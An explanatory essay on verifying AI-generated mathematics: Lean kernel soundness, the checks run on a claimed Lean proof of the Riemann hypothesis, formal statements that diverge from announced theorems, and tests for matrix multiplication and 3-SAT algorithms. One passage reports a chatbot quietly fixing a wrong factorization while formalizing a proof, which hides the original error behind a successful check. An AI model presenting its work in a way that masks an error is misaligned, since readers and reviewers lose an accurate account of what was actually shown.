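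De Moura's evidence answers Paulson's general point well, but Paulson was right that two checkers can fail together. According to the Lean Language Reference, a later release fixed another kernel bug, and nanoda had also accepted the bogus proof that bug allowed.

The better remedy is a kernel proved never to accept a false theorem. Carneiro had been working towards one for years, and *Lean4Lean* (2024) reports that the work exposed a soundness bug. After the July scare, Breitner supervised Anthropic's Claude in writing a new kernel, con-leche, and a proof that everything the kernel accepts holds in a model built from set theory. Con-leche checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds, according to de Moura's *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026).

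This is somewhat circular, because the official kernel checked the proof about con-leche. Lean's compiler could also introduce an error when it turns con-leche into a running program. To guard against that, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into a Rust kernel called con-ron, and he proved that con-ron follows the same checking procedure. A compiler bug would now have to affect two unrelated compilers to go unnoticed.

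Even a perfect kernel can't protect against bugs in the code around it. In September the security company Trail of Bits used a bug in Lean's function for cutting up text to get blue check marks on a nonsensical proof of Fermat's last theorem. In *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), Trail of Bits stresses that the kernel's logic was not at fault. The bug affected every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1.

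### Seventeen million lines and no paper

The largest test of this came on 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted a four-page note and 17 million lines of Lean. The note announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, which says where the zeta function can equal zero. Maier (2026) points out in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* that claimed proofs appear every year and almost all are wrong.

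Alpöge released only the Lean code, not a written proof. He had tried to get a written proof from Claude, but the attempts ran to more than 250,000 pages, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*. He thought it would be inappropriate to publish so much unreadable text.

Outsiders therefore had only one artifact, but it was the right one for checking whether the claim was true. They also had a great advantage because Mathlib already contained a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis, which experts had vetted and Alpöge had not written for the occasion. The statement takes two lines: if the zeta function is zero at s, and s is neither 1 nor one of the known zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of s is 1/2.

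Andrew Sutherland of MIT spent the day running checks with the help of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, lists them with their timings:

- All 175,187 modules (the separate files of the proof) compiled without an error, and the main theorems depended only on the three standard axioms.
- The copy of Mathlib underneath was identical, byte for byte, to the official one, so nobody had altered a definition there.
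- Every module passed when Sutherland ran it through the official kernel again.
- He exported the whole proof as a file of about 62 gigabytes. nanoda accepted it in 28 minutes and con-leche in just over three.
- lean4lean accepted every module, although five of them first ran into its limit on the number of steps and passed only when he raised it.
- A comparison tool in con-leche confirmed that the theorem proved was Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis. It also matched four further theorems, one of which extends the result to a wider family of functions.

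The versions of con-leche and con-ron that came with Lean could not check the proof because they did not yet support one kind of type that it uses. Sutherland recorded the proof as unchecked by these versions rather than rejected, and used a newer con-leche. He also published fingerprints of the files, which are short codes that change if anything in a file changes, so that others could confirm they were checking the same proof.

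The official Comparator run was still going when he last updated the page that evening. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' joint statement, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), reported that the run had also confirmed the match. Dozens of people had compiled the code and produced the same exported proof, which con-ron and several other checkers had now accepted. The communities answered yes to all four of Buzzard's questions and said they were fully confident that the proof is correct.

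A mistake in the proof would have to get past all the programs that checked it, and nobody is known to have designed the proof to fool them. Two possible common weak points are that Alpöge built the library for Lean 4.33.1, which still had the bug that Trail of Bits found, and that Claude both helped find the proof and wrote con-leche. Nanoda has neither problem, since Bailey wrote it in Rust. Together, these checks are far stronger evidence than the 99% certainty that Hales got from his referees.

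Mathematicians still had no explanation of why the hypothesis is true. Alpöge admitted that he had released the argument before mastering the mathematics around it. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that Terence Tao saw on a first look that the proof draws on large parts of modern number theory, and that Scott Aaronson expected extracting the ideas to take years. Until someone extracts them, specialists can't easily judge which ideas are new, credit the people whose work the proof builds on, or use its methods on other problems. Alpöge expects others to simplify the proof a great deal, and he may well be right.

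On the same day, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the generalized hypothesis, written without AI. Brian Conrad had been reading it for months. Within about eight hours, readers using AI models had reported problems in it. Masullo's draft gave an argument that people could follow and question, which Alpöge's release did not, but the draft had no formal proof to settle whether the argument worked.

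### When the files stay private

The communities that certified Alpöge's theorem needed only the Lean files from him. If he had posted just the four-page note and added that Lean had accepted the proof, no outsider could have found out which statement Lean had accepted, which axioms the proof used, or whether the kernel version had a known bug. A claim that a proof was checked in Lean is testimony until other people can run the files. Such testimony can be honest and well informed but still wrong, as it was when Wiles announced his first proof, which turned out to have a gap.

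Publishing the files is not always enough for others to check a proof. Rerunning Comparator on the exported Riemann proof takes roughly 100 gigabytes of memory. One Lean project already has more than 50 million lines, and de Moura warns that the present method of checking with outside kernels does not scale to developments of that size. Files can also stop compiling on newer releases. When Artificial Wasteland tried its own 26 Lean files on the newest release, two failed to compile.

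When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its formal proof of Fermat's last theorem, which had 13 million lines, his computer ran out of memory. He told the company that he could make no claims about the work until he had seen it compile, and Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory to compile it.

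## Whether the formal theorem is the theorem announced

The kernel receives only a formal statement and its proof, so it can't detect when that statement differs from the announced theorem. Eigner, Süli and Hollós (2026), in *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute*, point out that in every check, the file the computer runs may not match the author's claim, and the computer's verdict on that file may be wrong. A proof assistant makes the verdict reliable, but somebody still has to compare the file with the claim.

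### A one-line proof of Goldbach's conjecture

Goldbach's conjecture, which dates from 1742, is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. This Lean file seems to prove it:

```
theorem goldbach (n : ℕ) (h : 2 < n) (he : Even n) :
    ∃ p q : ℕ, p.Prime → q.Prime → p + q = n :=
  ⟨0, 0, fun h0 => absurd h0 Nat.not_prime_zero⟩
```

Here `∃` means "there exist" and `→` means "if … then". The statement is therefore that there exist numbers p and q such that, if both are prime, they add up to n. The proof uses 0 for both. Since 0 isn't prime, the "if" part is false and the requirement holds whatever n is. If both arrows were replaced by `∧`, which means "and", the statement would be Goldbach's conjecture and this proof would fail. The kernel is right to accept the file, so running more kernels would not reveal the problem.

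Contradictory hypotheses have the same effect. A theorem about every n that is both above 5 and below 5 is true whatever its conclusion, because no such n exists. In a real file, the two conditions may be in definitions hundreds of lines apart.

The order of "for every" and "there is" matters too. "For every map there is a number of colours that is enough" is trivial, since each region can have its own colour, but "There is a number of colours that is enough for every map" is a serious theorem.

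Lean also assigns values to expressions that ordinary mathematics leaves undefined. In its natural numbers, which start at 0, both 3 − 5 and 1/0 equal 0. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) gives the example of the smallest natural number n for which x + y = n has no solution in natural numbers. No such n exists, because x = n and y = 0 is always a solution. Lean's function for the smallest member of a set returns 0 when the set is empty, so a Lean file can contain proofs of facts about a number that does not exist.

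The dangerous mistakes in a formal statement are those that make the theorem easier to prove. A mistake that makes the statement false is fairly safe, because no proof of it will compile. For example, Buzzard's Xena post has a version of Fermat's last theorem that doesn't exclude 0, which Lean counts as a natural number, so 0³ + 0³ = 0³ refutes it.

### How often statements go wrong

The available counts come from very different collections, and nobody should average them.

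In 2025 Azim Ospanov, Farzan Farnia and Roozbeh Yousefzadeh checked miniF2F, a standard set of 488 competition-style problems, each written in both English and Lean. They found discrepancies between the two versions in more than half. They also tested whether AI systems could read the English problem, write the Lean statement and prove it, giving credit only if the result matched the English. The best score rose from about 40% to 70% after they corrected the set, so some of the apparent failures had been faults in the benchmark.

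Machine translations of whole books have done worse. In spring 2026 Meta announced that AI had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, with 45,000 verified declarations. Bastounis and colleagues quote Lean users who then examined the translations. Meta reported that the system had formalized 56% of the target statements in one book, but Jack McCarthy could not find a single formalized statement without a fatal error. Brian Nugent found that the proved part of the algebraic geometry book was just what Mathlib already contained. These are complaints from readers, not a random sample. Still, Meta had relied mainly on other AIs to check that the translations kept their meaning. Eigner and colleagues explain that this is weak evidence because two systems that misread a claim in the same way will agree.

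Formal statements of famous problems get more care but can still be wrong. *Millennium Prize Problems in Lean 4* is a public attempt to state all seven Clay problems. In 2026 its maintainers corrected or withdrew formulations for five of them. The Hodge conjecture was vacuously true as stated, because no geometric object that met the file's definition had any points. The Yang–Mills statement was so loose that a two-dimensional toy model would satisfy it. An error in the P versus NP file put every decision problem into NP, so anyone could have "proved" P ≠ NP by pointing to a problem that no computer can solve.

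In OpenAI's October release, about 38 papers have Lean code that leaves out the main theorem. One of them claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which algebraists had been trying to settle since 1960. According to Buzzard, the theorem in its Lean file is the paper's Corollary 5.4. He considers that impressive in itself, but a reader who sees "Lean" beside the title could easily assume that Lean had checked a proof of the whole conjecture.

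### Erdős problem 124

In late November 2025 Boris Alexeev gave the formal statement of Erdős problem 124 to Aristotle, the company Harmonic's system for writing Lean proofs. Aristotle proved it without further help, and people quickly announced that AI had solved an Erdős problem on its own.

The problem starts from a few whole numbers d, each at least 3, for which the fractions 1/(d−1) add up to 1 or more. The numbers 3, 4 and 7 qualify, since 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1. The question is whether every large enough whole number is a sum of powers of the chosen numbers, with each power used at most once.

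The answer depends on whether the list includes the zeroth powers, which all equal 1. Aristotle's version included them, which allows a short proof. For any entry x, the powers of d below x add up to at least (x−1)/(d−1), so all the entries below x add up to at least x−1. Each entry is therefore at most one more than the total of the smaller ones, which is enough to make every whole number by adding entries, as with 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on.

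Stefan Burr, Erdős, Ronald Graham and Wen-Ching Li had published a harder conjecture in 1996. In their version the list may start at any higher power, and the numbers must have no common factor. Without the 1s the short argument fails immediately, because 5 is not a sum of any of 3, 4, 7, 9 and 16. They proved their conjecture for 3, 4 and 7. Erdős later restated the question without the condition on common factors, and it is unclear whether he meant to allow the 1s. Bloom's list used the later wording, and the Lean statement followed it.

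So Aristotle did prove the problem as listed. Comparing the Lean file with the list would not have exposed the trouble; that took people who knew the 1996 paper. Alexeev also found an ordinary mistake in the Lean code, which required the fractions to add up to exactly 1, although the comment beside it had "at least 1". He corrected it, and Aristotle proved the corrected version too.

### Two proofs of the same theorem

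A formal proof may establish the announced theorem without following the written proof published with it. Bastounis and colleagues compared OpenAI's written Navier–Stokes proof with its Lean files. They asked GPT-6 Astra to look for mismatches, then worked through two by hand.

One difference between the written proof and the Lean proof is in a bound on a function built from waves, each labelled by a pair of whole numbers k. Reversing a certain derivative can multiply the size of each wave by an amount that grows like |k|. The total stays finite if the waves of the original function shrink fast enough as |k| grows, and the smoother that function is, the faster they shrink. The written proof uses four more derivatives of the original function than it controls in the result, which leaves terms that shrink like 1/|k|³. The Lean proof uses five more, which leaves terms that shrink like 1/|k|⁴.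 Both sums converge, but the Lean bound is weaker because it requires one more derivative of the original function.

The other mismatch is in the argument that two solutions with the same starting data must coincide. The written proof bounds the effect of pressure using only the size of the difference between the two velocities. The Lean bound also involves how steeply that difference varies, and it is proved differently, without a published theorem that the written proof cites. The Lean version is stronger in one respect, since it holds at every moment and the written one at almost every moment.

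Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code shows the theorem is correct, and they do not claim that the written proof is wrong, so their title is more alarming than their findings. But they are right that the Lean proof does not guarantee that the written proof is correct, and mathematicians will read the written proof for ideas.

A small experiment shows how an error can disappear when a proof is formalized. A chatbot was given a bad proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative for x ≥ −1. The proof factored the expression as (x−1)(x+1)², which equals −1 at x = 0. The correct factors are (x−1)²(x+1). When asked to put the argument into Lean, the chatbot used the correct factors and returned a valid proof. A system that keeps revising until Lean accepts the result is likely to repair a broken argument, and a reader who sees only the successful check may conclude that the original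 was sound.

Eigner and colleagues call a file statement-faithful if it establishes the author's claim, with the same objects, conditions and quantities, and argument-faithful if it also follows the author's argument. A statement-faithful file is enough to support a claim that the theorem is true, but a developer who cites Lean as evidence that its written proof is correct needs a file that is also argument-faithful.

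Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no program can always translate mathematical text faithfully. Their argument uses definitions that make sense only if a certain equation has no solutions, and no program can decide this for every such equation. The result has little bearing on how hard it is to check one carefully written theorem.

### The Navier–Stokes theorem and the Clay wording

The Clay Mathematics Institute's prize is for a proof of any one of four statements. This is a simplified version of the list in Fefferman's *Existence and Smoothness of the Navier–Stokes Equation* (2022):

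| Statement | Where the fluid is | Outside force | What the author must prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | All of three-dimensional space | None | Every smooth start has a smooth solution for all time |
| B | A pattern that repeats in every direction | None | The same |
| C | All of space | Smooth, and fading quickly with distance and time | Some start and some force have no smooth solution with bounded energy |
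| D | A repeating pattern | Smooth, and fading quickly with time | Some start and some force have no smooth solution |

A and C could both be true, because A concerns fluids with no external force and C lets the author choose the force. OpenAI claimed C and D. According to the description of its Lean files, *NavierStokesAndEuler*, for every positive viscosity there are smooth starting data and a smooth force for which no smooth solution exists (in C, no smooth solution with bounded energy). This wording matches C and D.

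A reader comparing the Lean code with Clay's text should check that the code does not allow a rougher force than Clay does or define a solution more strictly. Either error would make breakdown easier to prove, the second because it leaves fewer solutions to rule out. Clay itself made the definition of a solution in D stricter when a later erratum required the pressure to be periodic, like the velocity. A Lean version with that condition proves slightly less than one without it, but it is the version Clay now asks for.

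On 11 September 2026 the Clay Institute announced that the problem "has apparently been settled", according to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026). Outside review was still under way then, including a check of whether the Lean statement matched the claim. Bastounis and colleagues searched the files for mismatches and reported none in the main theorem.

Many specialists had a different objection. According to Howlett's *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, most experts think of the problem without an outside force, and in September 2026 Luis Silvestre of the University of Chicago considered the Clay problem settled but the main one still unsolved. That month three other mathematicians proved that OpenAI's method could not work without the force. OpenAI had stated plainly that its fluid had a force applied to it, so this was not a mistranslation. The loophole was in Clay's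 own wording, and a faithful formal statement would include it too.

A correct list of alternatives can still produce an empty theorem if Lean is asked to prove "A or C". If A fails, some smooth initial flow has no smooth solution under zero force. C only requires such a failure under some permitted force, and zero is permitted, so C holds. "A or C" is therefore true whether or not A is, and proving it doesn't settle the problem. *Millennium Prize Problems in Lean 4* dropped a combined statement of this kind in June 2026, restored it in July and dropped it again in September.

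### What the remedies cost

The best protection is a formal statement that outsiders wrote before the proof existed. Google DeepMind's *Existence And Smoothness Of The Navier–Stokes Equation* gives all four Clay statements in Lean and predates OpenAI's proof. Outsiders then need only the developer's formal proof, and Comparator can confirm that it proves exactly that statement. Jason Rute argued in the Zulip Chat Archive for preparing such files for many open problems, but warned that they can also be wrong. Erdős problem 124 is an example. Writing these statements is also slow where Mathlib lacks the definitions. Buzzard mentions a proposed statement of the Hodge conjecture that needs more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib. OpenAI's model attempted about 4,000 problems, and experts can't prepare a vetted statement for every problem a company might try.

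Testing the definitions takes much less work and needs only the formal statement and the code that defines its terms, but it catches only the faults that somebody thought to test for. In Google DeepMind's file, the divergence, which measures whether fluid is flowing out of a point, must be zero. Lean gives it the value 0 wherever the flow is too rough to have a derivative, so a rough flow could wrongly meet this condition. The file therefore requires smoothness separately, and it includes small theorems confirming, for example, that a constant flow has zero divergence. The maintainers of the Millennium collection now ask for a test with every changed statement, to show that the statement is neither trivially provable nor trivially refutable.

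Eigner and colleagues propose a stronger test, but it requires the formal proof. The checker changes one condition or constant and runs the proof again. If the proof still passes where the change ought to matter, it never used that condition.

With a short list of main theorems, human readers can skip the proofs and read only the announcement, the formal statements and every definition those statements rely on. This worked well for the Riemann hypothesis, whose statement takes two lines on top of vetted definitions, but it works badly for the classification of finite simple groups, the building blocks of all finite symmetries. Buzzard counted around 5,600 lines of crucial definitions in the formal proof that the company Axiom announced in 2026, and he had met nobody who claimed to have checked the definitions of the 26 exceptional groups.

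Buzzard thinks the strongest evidence that Axiom's statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. This is a good argument against some errors. If a mistyped definition had left a real group off the list, the theorem would be false and no proof would compile. But a proof could still compile if the list had a spurious extra entry, or if the definition of "simple" excluded too many groups.

A second, independent formalization can expose choices that the first author made without noticing. The second author needs a precise written statement to work from, and Eigner and colleagues insist on using that instead of the first author's code. Somebody then has to prove the two versions equivalent. For example, Google DeepMind's file imposes the fluid equations at time zero and afterwards, while the Millennium collection imposes them only after time zero. This makes no difference for smooth flows,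 because the equations at time zero follow by continuity, but a reader comparing the files would have to work that out.

Software can reduce how much reviewers have to read. An AI can translate a formal statement back into English, though that translation can also be unfaithful. Jiang and colleagues describe a program that scores how well a formal statement matches its source. They conclude that the score may save reviewers time but does not establish that the meaning is the same.

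A developer that wants to keep its proof private can still publish the formal statement and all the definitions it depends on. These need not reveal how the proof works, and they would let outsiders start looking for a mistranslation before they see the proof.

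## Algorithms whose correctness outsiders can test

Outsiders can test an algorithm by running it and checking its answers, but what they learn depends on how much access the developer gives them. If the developer publishes the algorithm, anyone can study it and run it on any input. If the developer publishes only a selection of answers, outsiders can check those answers but don't know which failures were left out. The developer can also keep the algorithm on its own servers and let outsiders submit problems. They can then choose the tests but can't see how the algorithm produces its answers.

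### Matrix multiplication schemes as finite tables

A matrix is a rectangular grid of numbers, and programs for graphics, engineering and AI spend much of their time multiplying matrices. Let the first matrix have rows (a, b) and (c, d), and the second (e, f) and (g, h). Their product has rows (ae + bg, af + bh) and (ce + dg, cf + dh), which takes eight multiplications if you follow the formula. In 1969 Volker Strassen reportedly set out to prove that nobody could use fewer, according to Quanta Magazine's *Mathematicians Inch Closer to Matrix Multiplication Goal* (2021), and instead found a way to do it with seven:

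| Product | Left factor | Right factor |
|---|---|---|
| p₁ | a + d | e + h |
| p₂ | c + d | e |
| p₃ | a | f − h |
| p₄ | d | g − e |
| p₅ | a + b | h |
| p₆ | c − a | e + f |
| p₇ | b − d | g + h |

The top row of the answer is p₁ + p₄ − p₅ + p₇ and p₃ + p₅. The bottom row is p₂ + p₄ and p₁ − p₂ + p₃ + p₆.

Anyone can check the top right entry by hand. It is p₃ + p₅ = a(f − h) + (a + b)h = af − ah + ah + bh = af + bh, which is correct.

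For 2×2 matrices, a full check consists of 64 equations. There are 16 ways to pair an entry of the first matrix with an entry of the second, and each pair must have the right coefficient in each of the four entries of the answer. In the top right entry, af and bh need the coefficient 1 and the other 14 pairs need 0. For 4×4 matrices there are 256 pairs and 16 entries, so the check has 4,096 equations, which a laptop can test in well under a second. A scheme that satisfies all the equations is correct for every pair of matrices of that size, so outsiders can verify it from the published table alone.

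The same table also speeds up the multiplication of large matrices. The check never swaps the two factors of a product, so it still works if each letter stands for a block of numbers instead of a single number. Two large n×n matrices can therefore be multiplied by cutting each into four blocks, using the table to find their product with seven block products, and computing each of those in the same way. Each time n doubles, the number of multiplications grows by a factor of 7, so the total is 7^(log₂ n) = n^(log₂ 7), or about n^2.807. Chris Umans told Quanta Magazine that the exponent depends only on the multiplications and that the additions "sort of disappear".

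### AlphaEvolve's 48 multiplications

Using Strassen's table twice multiplies two 4×4 matrices with 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications. In May 2025 Google DeepMind announced that AlphaEvolve had found a scheme that uses 48 for matrices of complex numbers. AlphaEvolve is a system in which language models propose changes to a program and an automatic test scores each version. Applied recursively, the new scheme gives an exponent of log₄ 48, or about 2.792. It saves one multiplication in 49 at each level, so multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices, which takes six levels, needs about 12% fewer multiplications than with Strassen's table.

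Google DeepMind released AlphaEvolve's method for multiplying two 4×4 matrices with 48 multiplications, along with a notebook that checks it, but not AlphaEvolve itself. The method is a table of 2,304 numbers, because each of the 48 products needs 16 coefficients for each input matrix and 16 for the answer. The numbers are exact, so a program can multiply everything out and compare all 4,096 resulting coefficients with the correct ones, without rounding errors or access to AlphaEvolve.

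Within weeks, Jean-Guillaume Dumas, Clément Pernet and Alexandre Sedoglavic transformed the table into one that needs only ordinary fractions. This was an improvement for matrices of ordinary numbers, because the original table required complex multiplications. Each of those takes at least three ordinary multiplications, which more than cancels the saving.

Using 48 multiplications is a record only under certain conditions. Abraham Waksman published a method with 46 in 1970, but it relies on xy = yx, which doesn't generally hold when x and y are blocks of a matrix instead of numbers, so nobody can apply it repeatedly to large matrices. In 2022 AlphaTensor, an earlier DeepMind system, found a scheme with 47, but it works only in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0. The exponent of 2.792 was not a record either, since theorists had already reached about 2.37, though with methods that are useless at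 practical sizes.

A table also can't show that no smaller table exists. Quanta Magazine's *New Breakthrough Brings Matrix Multiplication Closer to Ideal* (2024) notes that even the 3×3 case is unsolved. The best known scheme uses 23 multiplications, and *Complexity Lower Bounds of Small Matrix Multiplication over Finite Fields* (Wang, 2026) proves that at least 20 are necessary in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0, one more than the previous bound from 2003. A program found the proof by working through classes of cases in 1.5 hours on a laptop. As with the search for Lam's projective plane, the proof is convincing only if the program covered every case.

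### Checking answers without seeing the algorithm

Some answers need no separate proof, such as the factors of a 300-digit number or a set of values that meets a long list of true-or-false conditions. An outsider can check either one directly, even if the program that found it is secret.

AlphaEvolve also produced certificates that outsiders can check. Google DeepMind ran it on more than 50 mathematical problems and reported that it matched the best known answer in about three quarters of them and beat it in about a fifth. One problem asks how many equal balls can touch a central ball of the same size in 11-dimensional space. The previous record was 592, and Google DeepMind released the positions of 593. Anyone can compute the distances between all 175,528 pairs to confirm that none of the balls overlap. This proves that at least 593 fit, but it doesn't rule out a larger number.

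A shortest route is harder to check, because the reader can measure the route but can't tell from it whether a shorter one exists. The program can also list every junction's distance from the start. The reader then checks that no junction's listed distance is more than a neighbour's distance plus the length of the road between them. If this holds for every road, no route can be shorter than the destination's listed distance, so a route of exactly that length is a shortest one.

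The product of two matrices comes with no extra information that would make it easier to check, and multiplying them again would take as long as the original calculation. In the 1970s Rūsiņš Freivalds found a much faster, randomized test. To test whether C is the product of two n-by-n matrices A and B, the tester chooses a random column r of n 0s and 1s, computes B times r, then A times the result, and compares that with C times r. This takes three multiplications of a matrix by a column, at about n² steps each.

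Suppose a service is asked to multiply the matrix A, with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), by the matrix B, with rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The correct product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the service returns a matrix C with 51 in place of 50. A user can test C by choosing a vector r and comparing A(Br) with Cr. If r is (0, 1), Br is (6, 8) and A(Br) is (22, 50), but Cr is (22, 51), which reveals the error. The vector (1, 1) also reveals it, but (0, 0) and (1, 0) do not, because they multiply the wrong entry by 0.

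The test catches any wrong product at least half the time. If an entry of C is wrong, changing the element of r that multiplies it from 0 to 1, with the other elements held fixed, changes the difference between the two sides, so they can't agree for both values. Twenty independent trials therefore all miss an error with probability at most 1/2²⁰, less than one in a million. For matrices with 10,000 rows, the twenty trials take about 6 billion multiplications, compared with a trillion for the ordinary method.

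The tester must choose r unpredictably and only after receiving the answer. A dishonest service that knew r would be (1, 1) could add 1 to one entry in a row and subtract 1 from the other, and the test would miss the error every time.

### What a finite number of tests leaves open

Freivalds's test and certificates verify individual answers. Someone who checks every answer doesn't need to know whether the algorithm is always right, because they can reject the wrong ones. But a claim that the algorithm is correct also covers inputs nobody has tried, so testing individual answers can't establish it.

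Testers who submit 3,000 random problems and get 3,000 correct answers can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below one in 1,000 for problems chosen the same way. Rarer failures can remain. Intel estimated that its original Pentium chip gave wrong results for about one in nine billion random divisions, and the chip had been on sale for more than a year when the mathematician Thomas Nicely noticed the errors in 1994. Problems from real users may also differ from random ones.

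Answers to problems that outsiders submit are stronger evidence than answers the developer selects, because the developer can leave out failures. Outsiders can include problems whose solutions they already know, such as factoring a number they made by multiplying two secret primes, so that the developer can't explain a failure by claiming that no solution exists. Correct answers show that the service has solved new problems, but outsiders still can't tell whether it used a clever algorithm or ran an ordinary one on 10,000 machines.

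Tests can't establish asymptotic running time either, which is how the number of steps grows as the input grows without limit. A program might take n² steps for every n up to a million and 2^n steps after that, and no test below a million would reveal it. Only a proof can cover all sizes. In October 2026, OpenAI published proofs of two running-time claims that no experiment could have confirmed.

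### The exponent of matrix multiplication

Researchers use ω for the lowest exponent that any method of multiplying matrices can reach or come arbitrarily close to. It is at least 2, because the product of two n × n matrices has n² entries. By 2026 researchers had lowered the upper bound to about 2.371, and many expected the true value to be 2. OpenAI's October paper proved that ω is at most 9/4, or 2.25. On 24 November OpenAI released a proof that ω is exactly 9/4.

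OpenAI's October proof shows that suitable methods exist without constructing them, so nobody could check the result by multiplying out a table. A table that multiplies v×v matrices with r products gives an exponent of log_v r, so a sequence of ever better tables would have been enough to prove the result. *What the Machine Invented* (2026), a survey of the ideas in OpenAI's release, says the argument is 13 pages long and was checked in Lean for complex numbers. It also quotes the admission that the argument gives "no competitive finite matrix size".

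Outsiders soon supplied their own proofs. On 22 October, *Multiplying matrices via polynomials* (Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam, 2026) extended the bound from the complex numbers to every field, meaning any number system that allows division by everything except zero. It also showed that the ingredients OpenAI used can't give a better exponent. *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) followed on 27 October. On 30 October, *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (Pass, 2026) showed how to construct actual tables whose exponents are as close to 9/4 as desired.

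Pass's construction gets extra products without extra multiplications. Suppose you want to multiply a polynomial A by each of four others, P₁ to P₄, where all five have the form p + qz. Three multiplications give the products of A with P₁ − zP₂, P₂ − zP₃ and P₃ − zP₄. Adding the first product, z times the second and z² times the third cancels the middle terms and leaves AP₁ − z³AP₄. AP₁ has no power of z above z², and z³AP₄ has none below z³, so you can read off AP₁ and use it to recover the other products one at a time.

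This doesn't save work yet, because the combined polynomials are longer than the originals. OpenAI's idea, which Pass generalizes, is to leave a gap between the two surviving parts and fit most of the useful coefficients of another product into it. With c multiplications you then get c + 2 results. Pass repeats the trick in many variables and turns it into a scheme for matrices, which can reach any exponent above

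(3/2) × log(1 + 3/(c − 1)) / log(1 + 2/c).

For c = 10 this is about 2.367, already below the old record, and for c = 100 it is about 2.261. As c grows, the two logarithms approach 3/c and 2/c, so their ratio approaches 3/2 and the expression approaches 9/4. Pass calls the algorithm "galactic" because its hidden constants are enormous.

November's lower bound is a claim about every possible algorithm, so no number of successful tests could support it, though a single table that beat the bound would refute it. Maier (2026) explains in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* that OpenAI's 111-page paper proves that multiplying two n×n matrices takes at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions. For 4×4 matrices that is 12, far below the 48 of the best general scheme, so AlphaEvolve's table does not contradict the theorem.

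The Lean version proves that ω is 9/4 over every field, but it leaves out division and the exact bound for each n. Maier notes that leaving out division hardly matters for the exponent, since Strassen proved in 1973 that algorithms over infinite fields can avoid division without a worse exponent. By 5 December, Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026) had reported that 592 rebuilt Lean modules passed both the official kernel and nanoda. The theorem named in the audit is a supporting result about networks, which OpenAI uses to reach the exponent.

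### An algorithm that nobody can usefully run

3-SAT is the problem SAT solvers work on, limited to conditions (called clauses) with at most three variables each. With n true-or-false variables, there are 2^n possible combinations of values. In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed that, for some fixed c above zero, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case. This is called the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), and researchers have used it to argue that many other problems are hard.

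OpenAI and Anthropic released separate refutations of the exponential time hypothesis (ETH) on 26 October 2026. Anthropic's model had found the core algorithm of its refutation on 16 October, and *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation* (Dias and Lima, 2026) dates the first version of OpenAI's paper to 17 October. OpenAI's algorithm counts all the solutions. Apart from a smaller factor, it takes 2^(K n log log n / √(log n)) steps, where K is a constant. Since log log n / √(log n) shrinks towards zero, the exponent eventually falls below cn for every fixed c > 0.

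The paper gives more than one method, and Dias and Lima explain the one in its main text with a small example. The example has three switches and two rules, "switch 1 or switch 2 is on" and "switch 2 or switch 3 is on". Five of the eight possible settings obey both rules. Because both rules involve switch 2, you can't count the settings for each rule separately and multiply the counts. You could if the rules had no switch in common. With 100 switches in two independent groups of 50, you would then try 2 × 2⁵⁰ settings instead of 2¹⁰⁰.

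The algorithm introduces an adjustable number, T. In the second rule, it replaces switch 2 with a blend, (1 − T) times switch 2 plus T times switch 3, where "on" counts as 1 and "off" as 0. The count becomes 5 − 2T. At T = 1, the second rule involves only switch 3, so the problem splits and the count is 3 × 1 = 3. The slope is −2, so the count at T = 0 is 3 + 2 = 5, the answer to the original problem. For larger problems the line becomes a curve, and most of the difficulty is in finding enough values of T where the problem nearly splits and computing the slopes there with little computation.

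OpenAI's Lean proof covers a slightly weaker bound than the one in its paper, with (log log n)² in place of log log n, as Popular AI's *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (2026) points out. Either bound refutes ETH, but a reader who needs the stronger one has to rely on the written proof.

The day after the release, Stefan Szeider of TU Wien found in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's best algorithm tries every possibility unless the input has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, so it doesn't help with smaller inputs. That number has 39,457 digits, while the number of atoms in the observable universe has about 80. OpenAI's paper didn't state the threshold, but Szeider computed it from the choices made in the paper and published a short program that reproduces it exactly.

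Others calculated thresholds for stricter standards. Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, compared the new algorithms with the best existing ones instead of with trying everything:

| Calculation | Condition | Smallest size |
|---|---|---|
| Szeider, OpenAI's algorithm | Does anything other than exhaustive search | 2^131071 variables and clauses |
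| Dias and Lima, OpenAI's algorithm | Proven bound beats trying everything, with a limited number of clauses per variable | About 2^(10⁹) variables and clauses |
| Majdoddin, OpenAI's algorithm | Estimated to beat the best known algorithms, with one clause per variable | About 2^(4.4 × 10¹⁰) clauses |
| Majdoddin, Anthropic's algorithm | The same | 2^33858 clauses, or about 2^420 after improvements |

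If OpenAI had withheld the proof and offered only a service, every test would have shown an ordinary exhaustive search whose running time doubled with each added variable. Testers would reasonably but wrongly have concluded that OpenAI's claim was false.

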